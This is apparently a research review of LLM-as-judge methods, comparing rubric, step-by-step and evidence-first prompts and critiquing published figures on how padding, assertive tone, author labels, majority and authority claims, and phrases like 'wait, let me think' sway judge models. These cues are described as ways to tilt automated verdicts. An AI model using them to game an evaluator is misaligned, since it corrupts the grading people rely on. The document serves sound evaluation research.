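On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary answer pairs, the merged prompt does better for three of the five judges. The figures are the percentage of 400 pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the human label.

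| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Step by step | Plain, both orders | Merged, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

A tie can be the correct verdict here, because humans labeled 24% of the pairs as ties. With the plain prompt, Gemini Flash called only 4% of the pairs ties. Running that prompt in both orders raised its ties to 13% and its agreement by 4.7 points, compared with a gain of 7.5 points from the merged prompt. Llama gained 3.0 points from running the plain prompt in both orders and 4.5 from the merged prompt. For these two judges, most of the apparent benefit of reasoning plus a rubric comes from running the prompt a second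 time with the order swapped.

Claude is the exception. Running the plain prompt in both orders improved its result by less than one point, so nearly all of its 11.5-point gain came from the merged prompt itself. Step-by-step reasoning alone produced a net gain of 7.2 points, correcting 62 verdicts but making 33 correct ones wrong.

The paper gives two different counts of the MT-Bench results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The abstract lists three (the merged prompt for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude), while the discussion lists only the first two. Both counts can be reproduced from the paper's p-values. The paper uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and the third with 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Claude's step-by-step result passes with the p-value of 0.0009 from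 a regression across all the prompts, but fails with the p-value of 0.004 from a test that uses only the pairs where one prompt was right and the other wrong.

An appendix gives yet another list of results that remain significant after correcting for seven tests. It also gives p = 0.012 for a Gemini Pro result that has p = 0.735 in the accompanying table, so the passage is probably left over from an earlier draft. The two merged-prompt gains are significant under either of the main tests, and Claude's gain from reasoning is probably real. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, the experiment could have missed true changes of up to four or five points.

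### Why might reasoning help where a rubric doesn't?

Soumik didn't design his experiment to explain the difference, and what follows is conjecture that his figures can only partly check.

The simplest explanation for Claude's 13-point gain in accuracy on LLMBar is that reasoning made it call fewer ties. On MT-Bench it called ties on 24% of pairs with the plain prompt, 24% with the rubric and 4% with the step-by-step prompt. Suppose its ties on LLMBar fell just as much. Then 20% of the pairs would have gone from a tie, which is always wrong there, to a choice. Choosing at random would get half of those right and raise accuracy by ten points, leaving only three points for better judgement. Two other results fit this explanation. The rubric changed neither Claude's tie rate on MT-Bench nor its accuracy on LLMBar, and GPT-4 gained nothing from reasoning in the 2023 experiment, where the prompts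 forbade ties. Soumik has released his individual verdicts, so anyone can test the explanation by counting Claude's ties on LLMBar.

This explanation doesn't fit the other judges. Llama's tie rate on MT-Bench was about 4% with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Gemini Flash's rose from 4% to 5%. If their small gains on LLMBar are real, they must have another cause.

The choice of criteria could explain why Llama lost accuracy with the rubric. Three of the five criteria are completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, and a detailed answer to the wrong question may score well on all of them. Only relevance clearly targets the fault found in most LLMBar pairs. When Zeng and colleagues used rules that put following the instruction first and counted extra material as a fault, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 7.7 points. The choice of criteria may therefore matter more than whether the judge has a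 list at all. However, Claude and both Gemini models used the same five criteria without losing accuracy, and even Llama's verdict didn't have to match its scores, because the verdict was a separate field. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the scores decided the winner.

A step-by-step prompt may also have had little room to help, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and may already have been reasoning in steps.

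### Author labels on sound and unsound arguments

The experiments so far concern cues in the text itself, but *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested labels saying who wrote it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated, from 1 to 5, the logic of comments on 48 news articles. Each article had one comment with a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition, and one without. The prompt either gave no source or said the comments were written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance or by AI with human assistance. These labels concern authorship, so the results don't carry over directly to claims of expertise.

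The same labels had a large effect on people. Among 505 participants, those who saw no label gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40, while those who believed a human had written them gave 3.35. The models' ratings changed much less, and with the direct prompt no difference between any two labels was significant after correction. The labels still had a small overall effect on the models, and all three rated the sound comments 0.21 to 0.33 points lower when the label was "AI" than when it was "human".

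Nahar and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to identify the main claim, look for flaws or fallacies, and explain their reasoning before rating. The label effect was already small, and the prompt clearly reduced it only in Gemini, where the gap in ratings between sound comments labeled human and those labeled AI shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. The gap stayed at 0.27 for GPT-5.2 and went from 0.33 to 0.32 for Claude.

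Only one comparison between labels was significant in these tests, and the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the text, Claude rated sound comments 3.21 with no label and 2.94 with the AI label when reasoning step by step. In the paper's table of averages, those are the figures for the direct prompt, and the step-by-step figures are 2.92 and 2.35. If the table is right, the gap roughly doubled with step-by-step reasoning, from 0.27 to 0.57. It's unclear which gap the significance test refers to.

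The step-by-step prompt also made the models stricter without making them more discerning. With no label, Gemini rated sound comments 1.90 points above fallacious ones when it answered directly and 1.64 points above when it reasoned first. This gap shrank in all 15 combinations of model and label, most of all for Claude with the "human" label, where it fell from 1.33 to 0.80. Telling a judge to look for fallacies may lead it to find some in sound arguments too. Because the prompt was specific about what to look for, this may not happen when a judge reasons freely.

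## Can a list of criteria make a judge easier to sway?

Telling a model to look for particular faults can have side effects. For example, models that checked comments for fallacies also marked down sound ones. In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues reported a more troubling side effect, in which padding and an assertive tone shifted judges' verdicts more when the prompt named four criteria than when it only asked which summary was better. These cues had almost no effect on judges that had to record evidence before scoring.

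If this result holds, giving judges a list of criteria, a common precaution, makes them easier to sway. But this harm is much less certain than it appears, because the three procedures also differ greatly in how often the judges called a tie.

### Three procedures and five small judges

The judges were Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. These are open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. Each judge, with its randomness turned off, read a document and two summaries of it. The documents ran from 500 to 1,200 tokens, or about 375 to 900 words. The prompt for the summaries asked for 500 words, so a summary could be longer than its document, which makes conciseness an odd criterion here.

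In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked this on 100 pairs. One judged 94 of them to be ties, and the other judged 92.

With the *direct verdict* prompt, the judge had to say which summary was better overall, or call a tie, and explain its choice in two to four sentences. The *criteria-guided prompt* was almost the same but added an instruction to evaluate the summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Both output formats put the verdict before the explanation. These judges write their output in order and don't reason at length first, so a judge that followed the format gave its verdict before it wrote anything about the criteria.

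Proof-Before-Preference, the evidence-first procedure, requires the judge to finish its notes and quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. But the printed prompt puts the notes, scores and verdict in one block, and the judge can see the document, the summaries and their labels throughout. If the team ran it that way, the "lock" on the notes was only an instruction, which the judge could ignore.

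Besides padding and an assertive tone, the team tested labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program. The labels appeared in five conditions:

- *Blind*: no labels.
- *True*: the nominally correct labels. On the paraphrase pairs, one of them was false, because a language model had written both texts.
- *Flipped*: the same labels the wrong way round.
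- *Placebo*: a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- *Revealed afterwards*: flipped labels first, then a second verdict after the judge saw the correct ones.

### Measuring movement towards a cue

Tapwal and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with and without the cue. Their *directional shift* (LDS) is the rise in the share of verdicts for the side that the cue favours, or zero if that share falls. Their *anchoring share* (LAO) divides this rise by all the rises together:

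LAO = LDS / (LDS + rise for the other side + rise in ties),

where a falling share again counts as zero. An invented example shows how the two measures behave. The three numbers in each cell are the percentages of verdicts for the cued side, for the other side and for a tie.

| Prompt | Without the cue | With the cue | Directional shift | Anchoring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 36 / 8 | 8 points | 8 / (8 + 8) = 0.50 |
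| Criteria-guided | 10 / 12 / 78 | 22 / 12 / 66 | 12 points | 12 / 12 = 1.00 |

The criteria-guided judge looks easier to sway on both measures, but the direct verdict looks easier to sway on the signed bias score, which subtracts one side's share from the other's. That score rises by 24 points for the direct verdict, from −4 to +20, and by 12 points for the criteria-guided prompt, from −2 to +10. The directional shift doesn't count the 16 points that the other side lost under the direct verdict.

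The anchoring share also doesn't measure the size of the shift. With true labels and the evidence-first procedure, Qwen had a high anchoring share of 0.77, but its directional shift was only one percentage point.

### Padding and assertive tone

The results for the two changes to the text are very similar. Each range covers the five judges.

| Cue | Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria-guided | Evidence-first |
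|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Anchoring share | 0.35–0.70 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.00–0.18 |
| Padding | Directional shift | 0.04–0.11 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Assertive tone | Anchoring share | 0.35–0.65 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00–0.15 |
| Assertive tone | Directional shift | 0.04–0.11 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |

The criteria-guided prompt performs worst in every row, and the evidence-first procedure performs best. Tapwal and colleagues say this ordering is consistent across the five judges, which is some evidence for it, although all five judged the same documents. They also call the ordering "statistically salient", but they report no tests and acknowledge that they have no confidence intervals.

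The shifts for the direct verdict and the criteria-guided prompt overlap. Suppose a judge was tested on 1,000 pairs, as in the label tests, and its shift was 0.08 with one prompt and 0.12 with the other. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on that 0.04 difference would be about ±0.05. Using the same pairs in every run should narrow the margin, but the published figures don't show by how much.

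The team also measured *explanation drift*, which is how much the judge's explanation changes when the cue changes but the verdict doesn't. They convert each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and compute

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

so that 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated. With padding, drift was 0.14 to 0.18 for the direct verdict, 0.22 to 0.28 for the criteria-guided prompt and 0.08 to 0.11 for the evidence-first procedure. The figures for tone were almost the same.

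Part of the evidence-first advantage may come from the format. That procedure requires a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes, so there is less text to change than in two to four free-form sentences. The drift figures also lack a baseline, such as the drift after a meaningless edit to the prompt. In the label tests, drift was 0.75 to 0.81, which would require the two embeddings to point in largely opposite directions. Two explanations of the same pair of summaries would hardly ever do that, so those figures are probably wrong.

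### What ties do to the comparison

In the blind condition, the judges called ties on 71% to 84% of pairs with the criteria-guided prompt and on 82% to 94% with the evidence-first procedure. Five judges gave 20,000 direct verdicts across the blind, true, flipped and placebo conditions without calling a tie. The printed prompt for direct verdicts allows ties, but an appendix describes the procedure as one that "cannot abstain". If the team's actual prompt ruled out ties, the experiment compared different rules about ties as well as different ways of judging.

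Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that forbidding ties can alone create the appearance of bias. They had nine open models compare résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called one at least 94% of the time. When ties weren't allowed, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and one ethnic group's selection rate was as low as 0.39 times another's. This apparently severe discrimination disappeared when ties were allowed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but they still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often changed their picks when the comparisons were repeated.

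*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices alone can't show how often a judge would have called a tie, so no later calculation can remove this problem from the direct-verdict counts.

The anchoring shares for padding and tone are also puzzling. Without ties, one side gains whatever the other loses, so the anchoring share can only be 0 or 1. A range of 0.35 to 0.70 means the direct-verdict judges must have started calling ties when one summary was longer, though they called none in the label tests. Averaging over several groups of pairs, some at 0 and some at 1, could also produce such values, but the paper's formula doesn't include that step.

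Suppose the padding test started from the same blind verdicts as the label tests. The published ranges then limit how often each judge could have been right with padding present, counting a tie as right. Judges using the criteria-guided prompt started with a tie rate of at least 71% and lost at most 16 points, so they still called ties on at least 55% of the pairs. Judges giving a direct verdict called ties on at most 20%. Padding may have spoiled more correct verdicts under the criteria-guided prompt, but judges giving direct verdicts had almost no correct ones to lose.

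### Labels moved the judges much further

Labels had far larger effects than padding or tone. In the blind condition, direct verdicts split almost evenly between the two paraphrases. With the true labels, Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr chose the summary labeled as a language model's in all 1,000 pairs. With criteria, the five judges chose it in 66% to 92% of pairs, and their tie rates fell from 71–84% to 8–22%. Under the evidence-first procedure, the tie rate stayed high and the few other verdicts split evenly.

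The published counts allow a direct comparison of the directional shift with the change in the signed score.

| Judge | Shift, direct verdict | Shift, criteria-guided | Signed change, direct verdict | Signed change, criteria-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
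| Zephyr-7B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude from the shifts that criteria amplify the effect of labels. But by the signed score, criteria reduced the effect for four of the five judges and increased it only for Qwen. The direct verdict couldn't score much higher on their measure, because a judge that starts near 50% can gain at most about 50 points, whereas one that starts at 10% can gain 90.

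The signed score isn't neutral either, because it counts a verdict that switches sides twice as much as one that moves from a tie to one side. A third measure assumes that a judge's hidden leanings across pairs follow a bell curve, and calculates how far the label would have to shift them to produce the new share. By this measure, the label had a larger effect on Llama and Qwen under the criteria-guided prompt, and on the other three judges under the direct verdict. So whether criteria made these judges easier to sway with labels depends on the measure, and for Llama the answer changes between the signed score and the third measure.

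#### Flipped and placebo labels

Flipping the labels barely changed the counts, although it should have reversed them. With the criteria-guided prompt, Gemma chose the first summary 680 times under true labels and 683 times under flipped ones, and Qwen chose it 867 and 861 times. If the columns track the texts, swapping the labels made no difference, and the mere presence of labels must have caused the shift. The columns may instead track the labels, in which case the judges favored whichever paraphrase had the words "language model" in its label.

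The paper uses both readings. Its formula counts these verdicts as movement *against* the flipped label, which gives the direct verdict an anchoring share of about zero, while its appendix describes them as strong anchoring. The paper also reports a shift of 0.666 for Qwen under flipped labels with the criteria-guided prompt, but the raw counts give zero if the columns track the texts and 0.693 if they track the labels. Several placebo figures don't match their raw counts either, so the anchoring shares for these two conditions are hard to rely on.

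The raw placebo counts at least show that an empty badge can change a judge's choices. In direct verdicts, the number of times Gemma chose the first summary rose from 540 to 960, while Qwen's count fell from 460 to 230. With criteria, Qwen chose the second summary 770 times, up from 104. The evidence-first procedure again produced ties on more than 80% of pairs.

When the team also gave the judges two copies of the same summary with different labels, the judges called a tie on about 98% of the pairs. The paper doesn't specify which procedure the judges used, but if it was the direct verdict or the criteria-guided prompt, labels seem to matter mainly when the judge can find a difference in wording to justify a choice.

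#### Changing the verdict after the reveal

When the judges saw flipped labels and then the correct ones, they changed between 76% and 85% of their direct verdicts and between 76% and 82% of their criteria-guided ones, so the criteria made little difference here. With the evidence-first procedure, the judges changed between 5% and 22% of their verdicts.

Besides the label, the correction itself may have an effect, because a second message that corrects the first can look like a hint that the verdict was wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often defer to a user who challenges them in a follow-up message, though they frequently identify the right answer when they judge both positions side by side.

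Gemma's results under the evidence-first procedure suggest that the second message had an effect of its own. In separate runs, Gemma called ties on about 92% of pairs with either set of labels, so having the correct labels from the start didn't lead it to name more winners. But when the second message revealed the correct labels, Gemma changed 22% of its verdicts. Only about 8% of its earlier verdicts had named a winner, so at least 14% of all pairs must have gone from a tie to a winner.

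### Does an assertive tone inflate the criteria?

Tapwal and colleagues explain the result for tone by saying that "rubric dimensions such as fluency/authority are over-rewarded by assertive tone". This is plausible because a confident summary may well sound more fluent, and a judge told to consider fluency may give that impression more weight. But authority was not among the four criteria, and the experiment doesn't test the part about fluency.

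Testing it would require a score for each criterion, which the printed criteria-guided prompt doesn't call for. Without those scores, we can't tell whether the assertive summary gained on fluency, on accuracy or on no specific criterion.

The results for padding also fit the explanation badly. If particular criteria caused the effect, one would expect padding and tone to behave differently, because redundant text should lose on conciseness, which was one of the criteria, and adds nothing to completeness. Yet the two cues produced nearly the same shifts under the criteria-guided prompt. The judge's explanations don't point to tone either, since the team's automatic scorer found them in line with the tone cue about as often with criteria (50% to 70% of cases) as without (48% to 67%).

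Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a halo effect in which judges give similar scores on every criterion, so a good impression on one criterion could raise the scores on the others. The list may also encourage the judge to find differences between texts where none exist. The blind tie rates are evidence against that, unless the direct verdict did not allow ties.

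"Assertive tone" also covers both adding boosters such as "clearly" and removing hedges such as "may". *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested the two separately by having GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review rewritten versions of 504 research papers. More hedging consistently lowered the scores. Removing the added boosters from the confident versions changed scores significantly only for Claude, which scored the versions with boosters higher.

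Removing a hedge from a summary can change the facts. If the source states that a drug *may* cause headaches, a summary that claims it *does* is more assertive and less accurate. Tapwal and colleagues describe their rewrites as factually unchanged, so this shouldn't have happened, but a judge might still take a firmer statement to be more accurate or complete. Tone might then inflate scores for accuracy rather than fluency, if it inflates any.

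Evidence from stronger judges doesn't suggest that criteria generally do harm. Soumik's rubric noticeably lowered accuracy for only one of his five judges. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning turned on, on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. One prompt asked for criteria and exact evidence from each answer before the verdict. Compared with an ordinary prompt, it didn't noticeably increase the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped. That share changed by −1.5 points for Claude (95% interval −3.3 to +0.3) and −0.5 for GPT-5 (−1.9 to +1.1). Singh didn't test padding or tone, so these results don't contradict those from the small models.

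### Was the evidence-first procedure resistant, or just undecided?

The evidence-first results are the strongest in the paper. The shifts for padding and tone were 0.00 to 0.02, with no overlap with those of the other procedures, and the raw counts for labels were similarly stable. People also called ties on more than 90% of the pairs they checked, so most of the judges' ties were probably right.

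However, a judge that called every pair a tie would also get a perfect result here. The team doesn't report how the evidence-first procedure performs when one summary is clearly better. Its comparison of language-model summaries with ones from older programs doesn't settle this, because the team doesn't say which procedure produced those verdicts, and the verdicts include no ties.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs of answers in which both reached the right conclusion, but the one that displayed its sources left out or weakened a step in the support. Two annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When the strictest of five prompts told judges to ignore the display of sources, they almost never chose the weaker answer, but they rarely chose the better one either. GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in 2% of comparisons,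 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in 11% to 15%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. A test with only equally good pairs would have counted this prompt as a complete success, because a tie is the right verdict for such pairs.

Singh's experiment also included a form of evidence lock, and it made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. One call recorded the evidence, and a second call gave the verdict from that record alone. The share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9.5 points higher for Claude and 8.0 points higher for GPT-5 than when a single call asked for criteria and evidence. Agreement with human preferences was 4.3 and 5.6 points lower. Singh suggests that the record leaves out distinctions that the final call can't recover. In Tapwal's printed prompt, the judge can still see the summaries, so that evidence lock works differently from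 Singh's.

If the judge can still see the summaries, though, its notes may not decide the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In many of the cases where they ruled for one side despite mixed evidence, they had listed the opposing evidence themselves. This happened in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases for the two open models tested, and was more common for the other models. Computing the winner from the scores would make the verdict match them, but the judge could still choose scores to suit a verdict it already favoured.

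*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports better results for evidence-based scoring. A method with fixed criteria and traceable evidence agreed better with human scores in most of the paper's tests, and its scores changed less when the rubric's wording or order changed. These results are useful, but they don't measure how much padding, tone or labels affect the scores.

### What a replication would have to change

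A new experiment should add one element of structure at a time, so that any difference between versions has only one possible cause. Every version should put the verdict last.

| Version | What it adds | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct verdict with a short explanation first | (Starting point) |
| 2 | The names of four criteria | Whether the list itself matters |
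| 3 | A written assessment on each criterion | Whether reasoning along the list matters |
| 4 | A score for each criterion, with the total deciding | Whether binding the verdict to the scores matters |
| 5 | Notes with quotations before the scores | Whether recording evidence matters |

All five versions need the same rule about ties. Running each version with ties allowed and with ties forbidden would show how much of the original result came from that rule. The researchers should publish the full counts for both sides and for ties, with and without the cue, so readers can compute whichever measure they prefer. They should also show the judge each pair in both orders.

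Version 5 should hide labels while the judge writes its notes and show them just before it scores. If the shift then disappears, the labels had been affecting which evidence the judge chose. Padding and tone can't be hidden this way because they are part of the text. The reveal test needs a control in which the second message repeats the original labels, because any changes in verdict there can't be due to new information.

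The researchers could test the explanation about tone by removing fluency from the list in one condition and adding authority in another, then checking whether the shift changes and which scores rise. They should add boosters and remove hedges in separate versions, and have people confirm that the facts stay the same.

In addition to equal pairs, the test set needs pairs in which people agree that one summary is better and the cue is on the worse one. These pairs would show how often a cue makes the judge choose the worse summary, and how often a cautious procedure results in a tie when the judge should choose the better one.

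The sample should be larger too. If the runs were independent, an experiment like the invented example would need about 3,700 pairs per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two directional shifts. Reusing the same pairs in every version should reduce that number, and a pilot with a few hundred pairs could show by how much.

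## Are judges trained to reason harder to sway?

Reasoning training changes the judge model itself, whereas a step-by-step prompt changes only its instructions. As Kraishan explains in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), developers train reasoning models to think at length before they answer, and users can often cap that length. An ordinary model asked for its reasons may write only a few sentences, sometimes after its verdict. A reasoning model may first write hundreds or thousands of words, in a style it learned largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That training could teach it to catch its own mistakes, but this may help little when it compares two essays. Results for one kind of model therefore may not hold for the other. Mammen and colleagues' endorsement tests don't establish whether trained reasoning makes a judge harder to sway, because their reasoning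 models answered without reasoning.

### One model with thinking on and off

Some models let users turn the thinking phase on or off, so the same model can be tested both ways. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. Turning thinking on raised the 4B model's average accuracy across four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%.

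The team ran its bias tests only on the 4B model, using 1,000 samples. The table shows how consistent its verdicts were, in percent.

| Change to the pair | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| Author named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
| Author given a demographic label | 87.80 | 93.19 |
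| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.19 | 93.76 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.86 | 83.48 |
| Average | 85.3 | 91.1 |

The model, its size and the prompt were the same in both columns, though the sampling settings differed slightly. By the team's estimate, thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation in total, and about four to seven times as much for the text the judge wrote. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because combining several verdicts with thinking off took three times as much computation as a single verdict and raised average accuracy by less than one point. The team didn't try that control in the bias tests.

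Claimed authority was barely tested, because "Human Expert" was one of three names in the author test and the results pool all three. That test showed the smallest gain from thinking, and consistency on difficult chat questions fell from 85.68% to 83.69%, a change small enough to be noise.

Part of the overall improvement may come from judges becoming steadier in general. Thinking raised consistency by 5.2 points for the majority claim, but also by 4.6 points for a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. Without a repeat run on unaltered pairs, we can't tell how many of the changed verdicts were random.

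It's also unclear whether the figures measure consistency, as the paper's text has it, or accuracy, as in the table's caption. This matters most for padding, which the team tested in only two categories. Without padding, the thinking judge's accuracy in those categories averaged 87.4%, against 68.6% with thinking off. If the padding figures are also accuracy, the thinking judge's lead shrank from 18.9 points to 9.6 when the worse answers got longer. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but on this reading the thinking judge was more accurate without being harder to sway with length.

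Newer judges may be less swayed by length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns that the result may not hold for other rubrics or tasks.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary siblings

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared separate models from the same families. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning model R1-70b with Llama 3.3-70B, from which it was built. GPT-4o was a fifth judge. They used eight datasets of 100 items each. Four contained pairs of answers with a known preference, and four contained ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Choosing an exam option is closer to answering a question than to judging answers, but the team treats both tasks as judging.

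The majority claim and the authority cue always supported a wrong answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across four datasets.

| Model | Majority, preference | Majority, factual | Authority, preference | Authority, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
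| R1-70b (reasoning) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to majority claims on preference tasks. Yet R1 lost 12 points less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart, and R1-70b lost 9 points less than its own. Both losses were still large. GPT-4o lost far less than either model despite having no trained thinking phase, so its resistance must come from something else.

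Results for the authority cue were mixed on the factual questions. R1 lost half as much accuracy as V3, but its whole advantage came from mathematics and chemistry, and the two lost almost the same amount in history and psychology. R1 had answered over 90% of the mathematics and chemistry questions correctly without the cue, so it could probably work out the answers itself. R1-70b did worse than Llama overall, losing 32 points in history and 26 in psychology.

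On preference tasks, authority cues did not lower accuracy on average and sometimes raised it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the judge to check the answer more carefully. But the cues also differed between the two kinds of task. Their preference example adds only a citation of a book to an answer, whereas their factual example has a Harvard professor endorse one option as right. This may partly explain why the results differed.

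The results for position contradict the claim that reasoning models are especially drawn to the last answer. Averaged over the preference datasets, R1 scored 11 points higher when the better answer came second and R1-70b scored 5 points higher, compared with 35 points for V3, which is not a reasoning model. On chemistry questions, V3's score fell from 57% with the right option first to 37% with it last, while R1's went from 92% to 91%.

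Distraction, such as a note that one answer "will go hiking this weekend", also affected reasoning models less. When the note concerned the better answer, accuracy on the Emerton preference set fell by 12 points for R1 compared with 30 for V3, and by 4 for R1-70b compared with 20 for Llama. The paper's text gives R1's loss as 18 points, but that is the average for all five models. On factual questions, distraction changed R1's accuracy by at most 4 points and V3's by at most 8.

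These figures are less precise than they look. R1-70b's accuracy on mathematics with no cue was 37% in one test and 57% in another. In the majority test, each reasoning model had identical results for history and psychology, which suggests a copying error. The larger differences between sibling models are more credible because they recur across several datasets.

### When text resembling careful thought is the cue

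Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 favours later answers because it has learned a pattern in which reasoning comes first and the conclusion last. When they tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the DeepSeek models chose the second answer more often. They call this *superficial reflection bias*, meaning that text resembling careful thought makes what follows it look better considered.

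V3 responded to the phrase much as R1 did, so training to reason can't be the whole cause. Wang's team suggests that the DeepSeek models share training data. The team doesn't describe a control with a neutral phrase of similar length, which would be useful because irrelevant sentences also swayed these judges. It also didn't test the phrase inside an answer, where it would appear when a judge grades text by other reasoning models.

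Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found a related preference in Qwen3-8B for the answers it reaches last. When the model had reached one answer midway through its reasoning and another at the end, they asked it to choose between the two without saying which was which. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of disagreements on one benchmark and 95.1% on another. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 0% and 6.7% of the time, respectively.

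Shen and Yao interpret this as a preference for answers produced by longer reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model works through the question again, reaches the same conclusion and picks the matching option. Either way, a model asked to review its own change of mind was unlikely to return to a correct first answer.

### Warnings, self-reflection and examples

Wang's team tried three remedies. First, they used the system prompt to warn the judge to form its own view before considering popular opinion, check experts' claims, treat positions equally and ignore irrelevant details. Second, they used a self-reflection prompt to ask the judge to check itself for bias and correct it, without naming a particular cue. Third, they gave the judge five worked examples for the cue being tested.

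The table shows how many points each remedy added to accuracy with the cue still present. The figures are averages over the three ordinary models and the two reasoning models, on one preference dataset (Truthy-DPO) and on chemistry questions.

| Cue and task | Model type | Warning | Self-reflection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference | Ordinary | +22 | +8 | +28 |
| Majority, preference | Reasoning | +15 | +12 | +24 |
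| Majority, chemistry | Ordinary | −4 | +8 | +8 |
| Majority, chemistry | Reasoning | +2 | +8 | −3 |
| Authority, preference | Ordinary | +1 | +1 | +14 |
| Authority, preference | Reasoning | +3 | 0 | +12 |
| Authority, chemistry | Ordinary | +14 | +16 | +20 |
| Authority, chemistry | Reasoning | +14 | +16 | 0 |

The team concludes that self-reflection suits reasoning models particularly well, but these averages show a small advantage in only one of the four tests. Examples did favour ordinary models on chemistry, although in the majority test this advantage came entirely from Llama, which gained 38 points while GPT-4o lost 13. No remedy changed average accuracy by more than five points in the position tests.

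The large gains on preference tasks may not come entirely from resistance to the cue. With examples, all five judges scored higher under the majority claim than they had with no claim. Llama scored 68% without the claim, 40% with it, and 80% with both the claim and the examples. The examples may have improved its judgement in general. But the cue in this experiment always favoured the worse answer, and in the examples the paper prints for majority and authority, the crowd and the professor are both wrong. A judge that learned to pick the answer the cue opposed would score very well here but fail whenever the majority was right. Testing the remedies with no cue, and with cues that sometimes favour the better answer, would separate these explanations.

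### Does more reasoning keep helping?

If thinking helps, a higher thinking limit might help more. Kraishan tested this by varying the limit from zero to 8,192 tokens (word pieces) on 30 management decisions. Each decision had a plain version and one with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number or a different framing. The models chose an option on a scale, and the bias score was how far their choice shifted between versions, as a share of the scale's length. The task was decision-making rather than judging, but the cue stayed the same as the thinking limit changed.

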